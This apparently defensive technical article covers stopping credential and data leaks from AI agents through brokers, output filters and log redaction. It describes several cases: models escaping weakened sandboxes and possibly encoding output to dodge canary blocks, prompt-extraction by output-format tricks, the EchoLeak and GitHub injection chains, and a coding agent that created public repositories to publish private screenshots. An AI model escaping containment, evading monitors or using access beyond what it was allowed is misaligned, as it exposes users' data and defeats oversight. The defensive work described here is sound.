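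Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The weaknesses made escape easier, so these rates do not predict how often a model would do the same in a well-built system.

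The drop from 39% partly reflects an unusually bad starting point. Anthropic says Mythos 5 seems to be an outlier on tests of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. Anthropic is also cautious about applying simulated results to the real world. When it recreated incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. An outside tester saw the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated low severity.

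The improvement matters beyond specialist users because Anthropic built the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. But a 3.1% violation rate is easy to miss, since a developer who ran 20 independent scenarios would have a 53% chance of seeing no violations. A trial with no violations is therefore weak evidence that an agent will leave a key alone if it can reach one.

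### Four ways to supply a credential

The shop's software still needs credentials. A *credential broker* is a service that adds a secret to an approved request without exposing the secret to the model. The table compares a broker with three other choices.

| Choice | Where the secret is | What an attacker who controls the agent could get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | In the application and, by default, every program it starts | The key, which works until it expires or someone revokes it | Copies are hard to track |
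| Secret fetched by the tool at the moment of use | In the tool, during one call | The key, if the agent can read the tool's memory or query the store | Every tool needs access to the store |
| Credential broker | In the broker | Use of the key through the broker, but not the key itself | Another service to run and defend |
| Short-lived token for one user and task | In the tool that sends the request | A few minutes of access to one user's data | The receiving service has to support such tokens |

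An environment variable can be good enough for holding a credential if the program runs no model-written code and starts no other programs. It can also be better than a file. For automated jobs, NVIDIA suggests passing short-lived credentials to NemoClaw in environment variables so that the software doesn't save them to disk. The shop's assistant has no shell, so its main problem is that any program it starts can inherit its variables. A coding agent can look up its own variables, so they are a bad place for anything valuable.

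Fetching a secret only when a tool needs it shortens the time it spends in memory and makes it easier to replace, because the next call picks up the new key. This gives little protection if the agent can make the same request to the secret store that the tool makes.

### A refund through a broker

In the shop, a brokered refund for the cracked kettle could proceed as follows:

1. The model writes a refund call with the order number, an amount of $40, a reason and a destination. The call has no field for a key.
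2. The shop's software checks the call and sends the approved refund to the broker, which runs on a separate machine. It attaches a token that identifies the customer, the order and the permitted action.
3. The broker verifies the token and applies its own rule, which allows the payment key only in refund requests to the payment company's address.
4. The broker reads the payment key from an encrypted store, adds it to the request and sends the request.
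5. The payment company makes the refund and replies to the broker.
6. The broker returns only the refund number and the amount. It records the time, the customer and the name of the key it used, but not the key's value.
7. The shop's software adds the result to the context, and the model tells the customer that her money is on its way.

The address in step 3 must be fixed because, if the model could choose it, an injection could make the broker send the payment key to an attacker's server. For the same reason, the broker should not forward the key if the payment company's server redirects the request elsewhere, and it should have no function that returns a secret's value.

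Kody sells a service that lets AI agents use API keys without seeing them. Meta built its Muse agent on the same principle. In *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, published on Kody's blog, Dodds (2026) warns that every agent a team connects ends up holding real API keys.

### Short-lived and delegated tokens

A key that expires after 90 days is valid 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. If each leaks at a random moment before it expires, a thief can use the key for an average of 45 days and the token for seven and a half minutes.

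The ratio compares how long stolen credentials work, not how much a thief can take. The Binance attackers drained a large sum in XRP in four minutes. A short lifetime helps most when there is a long delay before the thief uses the token, such as when someone finds it in last month's trace. It helps less against an attacker who still controls the agent and can obtain a new token every 15 minutes. The service that issues tokens should therefore stop issuing them when the task ends.

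Limiting what a token can do reduces the possible harm even during those 15 minutes. A *delegated token* records whom a program is acting for and what it may do. The token in the brokered refund might permit one refund of up to $40 on the customer's own order. If an injection changed the order number to another customer's, the broker would refuse the request.

If the payment company accepts only permanent keys, the shop can combine the two methods by keeping the permanent key in the broker and issuing short-lived tokens to access it. The shop still has to protect the system that issues the tokens, because an attacker who controls that system can create as many tokens as they like.

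### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker keeps a secret from leaking, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the access that the secret provides. If the policy checks allow a wrongful refund, the broker adds a valid key to the request. In the Binance theft, for example, the attackers apparently used the signing service without ever holding the wallet's private key.

Gold (2026) is more confident in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*. An engineer with decades of experience in infrastructure and security, he gives his agents access to his Gmail password and to his SSH keys, which open remote machines. He still keeps the secrets in a vault, and the agents "generally" use them without seeing their values. This makes the password harder to steal, but an agent that can use it may be able to read and send his mail, so the mailbox's security depends on the agents behaving well.

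Old copies of keys can also let an agent bypass a broker. In *AI Insider Threat*, an article for GitGuardian, McDaniel (2026) points out that an agent can reach more than its official account allows, because keys in settings files, logs and open command-line sessions let it act as someone else. If the shop installs a broker but leaves the payment key in an old settings file, an agent that finds the file can use the key without following the broker's rules.

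The broker is an attractive target because it holds many secrets. The shop can limit the damage from a break-in by using separate brokers for payments and email, and by giving each key the narrowest permissions the outside service offers. Both measures add work, and a small shop may reasonably prefer one well-maintained broker to several neglected ones.

### Detecting and repairing a leak

The shop has to notice a leak before it can respond by revoking the key. A *canary token* is a fake secret or unique link that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a variation for agents. Anthropic's business customers can place fake credentials where an agent has no reason to go, and software blocks any request to the model that contains one. Anthropic checked recordings of 1,753 sessions in weakened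 sandboxes. Models had escaped in 1,294 of them, and the fake credentials would have triggered a block in 1,209 of those (93%).

A replay can't show how a model would have reacted to the block, and Anthropic warns that some models may try to get around it by encoding their output. The method also misses a program that uses a fake key without showing it to the model, although an alarm at the service the key appears to unlock could still catch this. A customer who learned the fake value could put it in tickets to make the assistant fail, and the shop would then have to replace the value.

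Once the shop knows a real key has leaked, it should revoke the key before doing anything else. Deleting the file that exposed the key leaves it working for anyone who has already copied it. Revocation stops refunds until a new key is in place, so the shop has good reason to practise replacing the key beforehand.

The next step is to check the payment company's records for any use of the key between the leak and its revocation. The records might show refunds that match no ticket, or new keys that the thief created with the old one. Those new keys may survive the revocation, so the shop has to revoke them too. The shop should do this check before installing a replacement key, because an attacker who still controls the machine could steal that key as well. With a broker, the shop has to install the replacement in only one place.

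The last step is deleting copies of the old key. They may remain in repository histories, saved command approvals, agent conversations and backups, and the shop may be unable to delete those held by other companies. The copies no longer grant access to anything, but removing them prevents false alarms, which makes the next real leak easier to spot.

Many organisations are slow to take even the first step. Sonar cites a 2025 Verizon report in which the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days. TurboGeek cites a GitGuardian figure that 64% of secrets were still unrevoked after three years. The two figures must cover different groups of leaks, because a median of 94 days means owners dealt with half of them within about three months. In either case, a 15-minute token would have expired long before anyone responded.

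## Stopping secrets from leaving in answers and other outputs

A broker keeps the shop's payment key out of the context, but the assistant still needs private data, such as the customer's order and address, to answer a question about a parcel. The model may also receive a key that someone left in a help page. The application can stop the data and the key from leaking by checking the model's output before sending it on.

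The reply on the customer's screen is only one of the outputs to check.

| Output | How data can leave in it |
|---|---|
| Chat reply | The text repeats a key or a stranger's address |
| Structured response | The browser receives fields that the page doesn't display, such as a tool's full result |
| Link | The web address contains data, which reaches the server when someone clicks |
| Image | The address contains data, and the *client* (the program that displays the answer) loads it without a click |
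| Generated code, commits and comments | Code contains a working key, or a public comment quotes a private file |
| Screenshot | The picture shows customer records |
| Note about an edit | A remark about what the model removed names the removed item |

### Secrets in the system prompt

Developers sometimes put a secret in the system prompt and tell the model not to reveal it. The shop might include a staff discount code so that the assistant can give it to employees. The model would then receive the code with every customer's request, and only its choice of words would keep the code out of its reply. The instruction influences that choice, but so does the customer's message. Microsoft (2025) classes system prompts as a probabilistic defence, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out.

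*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised attack by the security company Quarkslab on a client's support assistant. The team asked the assistant about itself in various ways, but the first 129 attempts revealed nothing. The team then asked for a different output format instead. The first such request failed, but the second worked. After more than 200 attempts, the team had obtained the names of the assistant's internal agents, its tool calls with their values, the verdicts of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff.

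The system prompt never leaked, which is some evidence that a model can keep one secret. But a prompt that leaked in one attempt in 100 would still stay secret through 200 independent attempts about 13% of the time. The prompt's rule also protected only against the kind of request its author had foreseen. El Yadini's explanation is that such a rule "reads the question, not the answer". A customer's ordinary question about a claim gave the assistant no reason to refuse, even when the requested format brought internal data into the answer.

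El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is "the only fix that holds", and that LangChain, the framework behind the assistant, is not at fault. A filter works the same way whatever the question was, but it isn't the only fix, because an assistant can't disclose staff procedures that never entered its context. El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a replica to protect the client. The replica uses GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, and passes the model's output on unchanged. El Yadini says it shows how the attack works, not how often it works.

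The shop should write its system prompt as though customers will read it. The prompt can mention that refunds over $100 need approval, because software enforces that limit even if customers know about it. The discount code belongs in the software that applies discounts, which can first check that the user is an employee.

### Returning only declared fields

A developer can check outputs in this order:

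1. Return only the fields that the application has declared.
2. Compare their contents with known secrets.
3. Scan for text that has the form of a secret.
4. Stop the client from loading remote content automatically.
5. Restrict where links can lead.
6. Review anything that is about to become public.

The first check reduces the amount of text the other checks have to examine. The shop's web page might need only a reply, a refund number and a status. Ordinary software can keep those three fields and discard the rest of the output, including any tool result the model has added. It can also copy the refund number from the payment company's response and accept a status only if it is on a fixed list. The model can then write freely only in the reply, but a manipulated model can still put internal data there.

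Separating the reply from the model's other remarks also prevents a leak that needs no attacker. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to draft an email to a customer, then tells it to remove a sentence saying the shop suspects her of refund fraud. The model deletes the sentence but adds a note that it has removed the fraud suspicion. If the employee forwards the whole output, the customer still learns of the suspicion.

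Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such a note a *revision trace*. They searched three public collections of chatbot conversations and found 26,753 requests to revise something, of which 2,363 (8.8%) led to a reply with a trace. In the largest collection, the rate was 36.8% when the user withdrew an item altogether. In one conversation, a user about to send some code asked the model to remove a password from it, and the model repeated the password in a comment about the change.

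RevLeakBench measures how much these notes reveal, using 100 tasks such as writing messages, research briefs and software comments. Users withdrew or replaced an item they had requested, or asked the model to remove one it had added. Each task had a conversation version and an agent version, in which the model read the material from files. A separate automated reader then saw only the final output and tried to identify the withdrawn item.

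After a user withdrew an item, the six models mentioned the edit in 56.9% of conversation outputs and 50.3% of agent outputs. The reader recovered the item from 13.7% and 13.4%, respectively. Mentioning the edit caused most of these leaks. In a test on 1,239 outputs, the reader recovered 303 items from the original text, 24 after the researchers deleted the sentence about the edit, and 293 when they instead deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length.

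Even when the user had stated an exclusion from the start, models mentioned it in 35.6% of a matched set of outputs, compared with 64.6% after a withdrawal. An instruction not to mention the staff discount code may therefore lead the assistant to reveal that the code exists.

Zhang and colleagues also tested several defences. In this table, a task counts as successful if the model's output contained the required content and the reader could not recover the withdrawn item.

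| Defence | Item recovered: conversation | Item recovered: agent | Task successful: conversation | Task successful: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 13.4% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Restrictive system prompt | 4.9% | 10.5% | 78.8% | 71.3% |
| Separate field for the finished text | 0.1% | Not tested | 74.1% | Not tested |
| Opening and closing remarks removed | 0.6% | 2.9% | 83.2% | 80.1% |
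| Sentences about edits removed | 1.3% | 3.1% | 84.8% | 81.3% |

The separate field nearly eliminated the leaks, but 17.8% of requests produced no valid output. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caused most of these failures, and three of the six models filled the field correctly at least 98.5% of the time. The shop could use this method with few failures if it chose a suitable model. The last defence would be harder to adopt, because the benchmark supplied a list of names for each withdrawn item and the shop would have to compile its own.

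These results apply better to private data than to passwords. Only six of the 200 items that users could withdraw were credentials, and the reader recovered none of those.

### Searching the output for secrets

The second check compares the output with the application's known secrets. If the staff discount code is KETTLE-4471, a simple filter blocks any reply containing exactly that text. Another filter ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation when looking for the code.

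| Text in the reply | Exact filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| KETTLE-4471 | Blocks | Blocks |
| kettle 4471 | Misses | Blocks |
| the word for a water boiler, then forty-four seventy-one | Misses | Misses |

A person could work out the code from any of the three. The developer can add a rule for numbers written as words, but a language model can rephrase or transform a value in more ways than anyone can list. An attacker who steers the model can keep asking for a new version.

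Exact matching is still useful against accidental leaks. A model that repeats a key from a settings file by mistake is likely to output it unchanged, and a match on a long random key is almost never a false alarm.

The filter needs some record of the secrets, so an attacker could steal them from it. Instead of the secrets themselves, it can store a *hash* of each one, a fingerprint calculated from its value. To look for a 40-character key in a 1,000-character reply, the filter would hash all 961 runs of 40 characters and compare the results with the stored hash. An attacker can't realistically work backwards from the hash to a long random key. A short discount code is less safe, because the attacker can hash every likely code until one matches.

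The third check can find keys that nobody put on the list. Many services each start all their keys with the same few characters, which a scanner can recognise. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) also suggests flagging long random-looking strings and unusually long replies to short questions. For the shop, the rule for random-looking strings would also flag some parcel tracking numbers.

Pattern matching can't determine who may see a piece of private data. A reply about a customer's delivery can include her own address, but including a stranger's would be a leak, so the software has to compare the address with the logged-in customer's record.

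All these checks have to finish before the client displays the text. Chat applications often show a reply word by word as the model writes it, so part of a key could be on the screen before the filter finds a match. The application can hold back each passage until the filter has checked it, but this makes the assistant feel a little slower.

### Images, links and EchoLeak

A reply can leak data even if the person reading it is entitled to see everything in it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outsider could steal data by sending one email, without the employee clicking anything. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and published it on 11 June.

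According to Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, EchoLeak combined four ordinary features:

1. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox for material relevant to a question, so it could retrieve an outsider's email. An injection classifier had let the email through because it read like a normal business request.
2. Copilot could include links and images in its answers. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them.
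3. The client loaded images automatically, and the address of an image could contain data from the employee's files.
4. The client accepted images only from approved servers. One of these, a preview service for Microsoft Teams, would fetch an outside address on request, and so passed the data on to the attacker.

EchoLeak shows that fixed rules can have gaps. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and it had used one to block leaks through images after an earlier report. In EchoLeak, the link filter and the list of approved servers were both fixed rules, but the filter missed some forms of link and the list included a server that would contact any other server.

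Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It told Fortune that the flaw had affected no customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The repair took five months because Microsoft found further problems after a first attempt in April. Public accounts give few details of what changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began to strip embedded images and the missed type of link from incoming outside content, and that customers could set it not to use outside messages in some situations.

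Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a current rule that stops Copilot from using external email, including messages already in the mailbox. The rule removes the untrusted content that EchoLeak needed. But a sales team would lose much of Copilot's value because the team could no longer ask Copilot about customers' emails.

A year later, in June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a similar vulnerability, SearchLeak, which could let an attacker steal an employee's emails and files after one click on a Microsoft link. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* lists the attack's three parts as prompt injection, a timing flaw in the display of answers, and a weakness that made Microsoft's Bing service send requests for the attacker. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability, and ThaiCERT's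 *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports no known attacks that used it. In both cases, the data left through a Microsoft service that the client trusted.

The shop can avoid the problem by displaying replies as plain text. To include product photos, it can have the model supply a product number and the software insert the photo from the shop's own server. As a second safeguard, the web page can give the browser a *content security policy*, a list of the servers the browser may contact. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict policy to stop automatic leaks of this kind, although they compared defences only in theory. The shop should list a server only after checking that it doesn't forward requests elsewhere.

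The model can choose links from a short menu, such as "track my parcel" or "start a return", and software can build the address, so the model can't put stolen data in it. If customers need other links, the software can limit those links to approved sites and show the full destination. Even an approved site can receive data in the address, so the shop has to trust whoever can read that site's records. Blocking destinations on the shop's own network would not stop these requests, because the customer's browser sends them over the customer's connection.

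### Reviewing what is about to become public

A mistake in a public file can expose a secret to more people than one in a private reply to a customer, because anyone can copy the file before its owner notices. Generated code is a common source of such mistakes. Claude Code also saves approved commands, some with passwords in them, in a hidden folder. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) explains that if a developer publishes a project without excluding this folder, any keys in it are published with the code.

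An agent can also publish private data itself. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes how researchers at the security company Noma posted a request in a public GitHub repository, and an agent working for the repository's owner replied publicly with the contents of a private file. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got past them. Blocking agents that write public comments from reading private repositories would not have depended on how the request was worded.

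The largest known case involved no attacker. *PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow published on 29 September 2026, reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The leak affected 343 organisations, according to *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026). The images included unreleased features, a financial company's internal payment screens and a utility company's billing records.

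The developers had reasonably asked for screenshots to be attached to a *pull request* (a proposed change that colleagues review) to show that a visual fix worked. GitHub's tool for attaching images works in a web browser, but coding agents use text commands, so the agents put the images in a public repository and linked to them. Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. The agent reasoned that reviewers would not see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one.

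The workaround also spread between agents. At one software company, more than a dozen agents had saved it as a skill within a week, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used a small open-source program that publishes screenshots this way. Glow's figures don't show how often agents expose screenshots, because nobody knows how many they handled safely.

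Most companies would have struggled to notice the images. In 93% of cases, they were in a repository under an employee's own username, where a check of the company's GitHub account would not find them. Secret scanners process only text, so they miss what a picture shows. Software that extracts text from images could find a visible password or customer name, but it wouldn't identify a new button as confidential.

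A useful review therefore has to show a person the images, where they are going and who can open them there. A colleague who sees a screenshot displayed correctly in a private pull request has no reason to suspect that the file is public. Permissions can prevent many of these cases before any review. If an agent's token only lets it write to one private repository and doesn't let it create others, the agent has to ask the developer to attach any screenshot it can't attach itself.

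## Stopping secrets from being stored in debugging logs and traces

An application can log a key before a filter removes it from the reply to a customer. The logs need their own protection because they hold more text than the replies, and people without access to the customer database may be able to search them.

### What an AI application records

Ordinary web software mostly records events. For the cracked kettle, it might log one line with the time, the order number and the $40 refund. A full trace of an AI application also stores the text of the model's input and output.

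OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records programs keep of their own work. Its document *Gen AI* lists fields for applications that use language models and includes warnings about most of the fields that hold text.

| Field | Contents for the kettle refund | OpenTelemetry's warning |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The shop's system prompt | May contain sensitive information |
| Input messages | The ticket, earlier tool calls and their results | Likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data |
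| Output messages | The model's answers and tool calls | Likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data |
| Tool call arguments | Order number, amount, reason and destination | May contain sensitive information |
| Tool call result | Price, delivery address and courier's note | May contain sensitive information |
| Retrieved documents | Help pages and product reviews | None |

Retrieved documents can still be sensitive. The standard calls for logging at least an identifier and a relevance score for each one, but a developer who logs the full text will also log any key that someone left in a help page.

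A trace can also store the same data more than once. The order lookup returns the customer's address, which the trace stores as a tool result. The model then runs three more times, to write the refund call, the email and the final answer. Each time, the application sends and records the whole context again. One refund therefore leaves at least four copies of the address, and blanking the tool result removes only one of them.

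*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "secondary leakage" for data that reaches administrators or outside observers through logs, monitoring systems or caches. In its example, an AI travel assistant books a flight correctly, but the logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text, and the customer has no way of noticing.

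At the shop, the logs' readers could include every engineer, an outside logging company, and any coding agent that an engineer asks to find a fault. The coding agent adds a risk because traces contain tickets and reviews by strangers, which may contain injections. The inventory should therefore list the logs both as a source of text and as a place where data can end up.

### How printed output returns to the model

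In an agent, a secret can also travel from debugging output back to the model:

1. The author of a skill adds a line that prints an access token during testing, and forgets to remove it.
2. A user's agent runs the skill. The agent's software captures everything the skill prints and adds it to the context, because that is how the model learns the result.
3. The token stays in the context, where text injected later in the conversation can ask for it.
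4. If the application records full traces, it stores the token again with every later model call.

Developers often print a token while testing. In an ordinary program, an attacker would need access to the developer's screen or log files to see it. In an agent, the attacker only has to get text into something the agent reads.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a line in a skill for Google Workspace. It printed both the token that gave access to the user's account and the longer-lasting token used to obtain new ones. The researchers confirmed in a sandbox that an indirect injection could extract both tokens.

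Chen et al. and Li et al. both recommend that agent software redact printed output (remove or mask sensitive values) before adding it to the context. Developers who write their own tools can go further by returning only declared fields to the model and sending debugging messages elsewhere. A credential broker keeps the key from the skill, so the skill can't print it.

### How often skills print credentials

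Chen and colleagues call debug logging the dominant way skills expose credentials, but Li and colleagues, who looked at printed credentials in the same study as their shell experiment, call real leaks rare.

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | SkillsMP, February 2026 | ClawHub, March 2026 |
| Skills screened | 17,022, a random tenth of the registry | All 48,682 |
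| Main method | Run suspect skills with fake credentials | Trace credentials through the code |
| What counts | Credentials exposed in console logs, debug output or API responses | A genuine secret value that the skill prints |
| Skills with such a leak | 352 | 22 confirmed, about 125 more estimated |
| Share of skills screened | 2.1% | 0.05% confirmed, about 0.3% with the estimate |

Chen and colleagues searched for words and code associated with credentials, which left 3,156 suspect skills. They ran each one six times with Claude Code as the agent, three times on ordinary tasks and three times with hostile text in the content it processed. They used fake credentials, each with a unique marker, so they could recognise them wherever they appeared. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and judged 520 of them to be leaking credentials, 437 through carelessness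 and 83 on purpose.

The careless skills contained 1,371 separate issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) fell into the category that covers debug printing. This percentage is a share of the issues found, not of the skills sampled, and about 98% of the sampled skills had no such problem. The category also includes responses from outside services that contain credentials, so debug printing accounts for somewhat less than 73.5%.

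Li and colleagues used software to look for paths in the code from a stored credential to a print or logging command. It flagged 2,511 skills. The researchers reviewed by hand the 433 that had further evidence of a credential within a few lines of the command. Only 22 of these printed a real secret. The others printed things like a server's name, the name of a credential or a masked preview.

Another 2,075 flagged skills had no such evidence nearby. The researchers checked 100 of these at random and found six real leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group. Because the sample was small, the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 260. Even the upper figure would put the total at 0.6% of ClawHub, less than a third of the rate on SkillsMP, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference.

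Part of the gap comes from the method, because running a skill can reveal secrets that appear only at run time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In five of their six additional leaks, the skill read the secret in one function or file and printed it in another. Such leaks are hard to spot by looking only at the code near the print command.

The definitions differ too. Chen and colleagues counted a skill if it exposed a credential in just one of the three hostile runs. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 qualified this way after leaking in at most one ordinary run. In some cases, the injection may have made the agent look up the fake key itself, which would not be a fault in what the skill prints. The paper says 466 skills leak "during normal execution", but that count must therefore rely partly on runs in which the agent read hostile text.

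The registries may also differ. More than half of ClawHub's skills contain no executable code. Counting only the skills that do would raise Li and colleagues' estimate to about 0.7%. Neither team applied its method to the other's registry, so how much of the gap each cause explains is unknown.

A developer who installed 20 randomly chosen skills would have about a 6% chance of getting at least one that leaks this way at the lower rate, and a 34% chance at the higher one. At either rate, it is worth running each skill with a marked fake key before giving it a real one, then searching everything it printed for the marker. A clean result covers only the tasks tried, so the developer should also read the code's print commands. Using a model for that review saves time but misses some leaks. When Li and colleagues had a model review the 433 skills, it missed five or six of the 22 real leaks.

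Besides debug printing, Chen and colleagues found 77 skills that exposed credentials through insecure channels such as command-line arguments, which agent software may log along with the rest of the command. Another 107 skills had credentials written into their files. After the owners removed these, more than 50 independent copies of the projects still contained them, and only revoking the credentials would prevent their use.

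### Logs that strangers could read

A secret printed to a log is more dangerous if the log is public. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three platforms where developers host AI models. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing an application's log only to the application's developer, but its servers would send any user the log of any public application. Outsiders could also read Replicate's logs, but only with a long random identifier, which in practice limited the exposure to logs that developers had shared. ModelScope restricted logs to the people who ran the application. The access problem was still unfixed when the researchers wrote in June 2026.

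Developers could follow the platforms' advice and still leak secrets. Hugging Face tells them to enter secrets in its settings rather than in code, and they did so for 132,853 applications. Some of those applications printed the secrets while running. GitHub's automation service masks registered secrets in its logs, but Hugging Face masked only its own tokens.

Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications whose code appeared to log a secret. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests about 176 real cases, or roughly one in 750 of the Hugging Face applications that used secrets. As on ClawHub, the automated screen raised many false alarms and real leaks were uncommon. But the researchers excluded some applications that print a key only when an outside service fails. The shop should treat that as a leak, because outside services do fail and engineers are most likely to open the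 log when that happens.

The analysis found 9,372 applications with code that logs what users enter, ten times the number flagged for developers' secrets. The names and labels of the input fields suggest that 5,755 of these applications log prompts to language models, 138 log credentials such as OpenAI keys, and 62 log medical information. These findings come from code, and the study doesn't report how many people's data was in the logs.

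Some tokens reached the logs without any debugging command. Hugging Face put certain access tokens in web addresses, and popular web server programs record every requested address by default. In 15 public applications, a leaked token could have let a stranger control the application's code. The shop could easily make the same mistake, for example in a link that logs a customer in to confirm a refund. Such a link should work only once and expire quickly, and the server should leave the token out of its log.

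### Why redaction fails

Many of these leaks would have been harmless if software had masked the secret first. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 101 security faults in the logging code of 63 open-source projects. The projects are mostly unrelated to AI, but their logging code does the same job. Failed redaction was the largest category, with 43 faults. Masking was missing or came too late in 36 of them and worked only partly in the other seven. The study covered only faults that someone had noticed and reported, so the numbers don't show how often redaction fails in general.

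Apache Hive, a program for querying large data collections, copied each query into a performance log before redacting it. Apache Kafka, which passes messages between programs, masked settings whose names it recognised, so if someone misspelled the name of a password setting, Kafka wrote the password into a warning. Apache Samza, which processes streams of data, logged its entire configuration, including any passwords.

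Error messages can also leak data. In a separate fault, Hive put rows of users' data into the messages it produced when a query failed. Error reports often go to a different tool from ordinary logs, so redaction that covers only the main log will miss them.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether language models could find these faults. The best of the eight models they tested, all now old, put only 30% of the redaction faults in the right category. Current models would probably do better, but the task is difficult because, as in the Hive case, each line can look reasonable even though the lines are in the wrong order.

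### Recording less

A developer can protect the logs in this order:

1. Turn off the recording of prompts, answers and tool results by default.
2. Choose the fields to record by name and drop everything else.
3. Redact before writing.
4. Control access to records containing text separately from access to ordinary logs.
5. Delete records after a short, fixed period.
6. Scan the stored logs for anything that got through.

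An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* says that software should not capture user input or model output by default, partly because sending so much text can slow the application down. OpenTelemetry has since moved its rules for generative AI to a separate project. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, those rules are still in development and recording content remains opt-in, but support varies between programming languages. A logging library may not follow these rules, so developers should send a recognizable fake secret through the application and check whether it appears in the logs.

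Logging only the fields named on a list avoids the Samza fault, because a new password in the configuration stays out of the log unless someone adds it to the list. For the kettle refund, the shop might record the time, the ticket and order numbers, the tool's name, the amount, the result of each policy check, and the versions of the model and system prompt. These fields are enough to show what the assistant did without storing the ticket's text, the address or the courier's note.

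A developer who needs to log text can use the same filters as for replies, with stricter settings. Stricter settings are acceptable because masking a parcel tracking number by mistake in a log only briefly delays an engineer, while the same mistake in a reply would leave a customer without an answer. The filter has to run in the application's memory, before any copy reaches a disk or another company. If the filter crashes, the software should write only the named fields, never the raw text.

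Masking every value with the same word makes some faults impossible to trace, because an engineer can't tell whether two requests involved the same customer. The software can instead replace each value with a code calculated from the value and a secret key. The same value then always gets the same code, and someone who reads the log without the key can't check guesses against the codes. The key should be stored separately from the logs.

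Separate access matters because engineers can diagnose most faults without reading customers' text. They can use the named fields for everyday work and ask for the text of a particular request when they need it. Zhang and colleagues also recommend monitoring the readers, for example to detect someone who repeatedly opens one customer's records.

An engineer who turns on detailed logging during an emergency can easily forget to turn it off, so it should turn off automatically after about an hour. Ten of the 101 faults that Yuan and colleagues collected involved the logging level, the setting that controls how much detail a program records.

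### What imperfect redaction leaves behind

Even a good filter misses some secrets, and the misses accumulate until the application deletes them. Suppose 1,000 secrets a day reach a logging system that redacts 98.5% of them. The remaining 1.5% is 15 secrets a day. If the company keeps its logs for 30 days, the store will hold 450:

1,000 × (1 − 0.985) × 30 = 450

These figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any system. The next table shows how the result depends on redaction and retention.

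| Share redacted | Stored each day | Held with 7-day retention | Held with 30-day retention | Held with 90-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 350 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 98.5% | 15 | 105 | 450 | 1,350 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 7 | 30 | 90 |

Cutting retention from 30 days to seven removes about three-quarters of the stored secrets, even if the filter doesn't improve. Keeping secrets out of the text reduces the number stored just as directly. If a credential broker reduced the 1,000 secrets a day to 100, the store would hold 45 under the original settings.

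Counting stored secrets overstates the danger if most of them have expired. With 15-minute tokens, a thief who copied the whole store at a random moment would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a working token. With permanent keys, all 450 entries could still work. But they might all be copies of one key, since a filter that misses a key's format will miss it every time. In that case, revoking the key would make every entry useless.

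The true redaction rate is hard to know. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the share of sensitive-labelled fields that the software masks before storage, and investigating at once if it falls. This helps reveal when an update has broken the filter. But the measure leaves out unlabelled secrets, such as a password that a customer types into a ticket, so a company could report 100% while still storing passwords every day.

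Planting fake secrets gives a better estimate. The shop could put 100 of them in test tickets, tool results and error messages, then search the stored logs. If none turned up, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, or up to 30 stored secrets a day if the filter handles 1,000. The fakes also need to resemble what customers and employees write, because a filter may catch every neatly formatted key and miss a password in the middle of a sentence.

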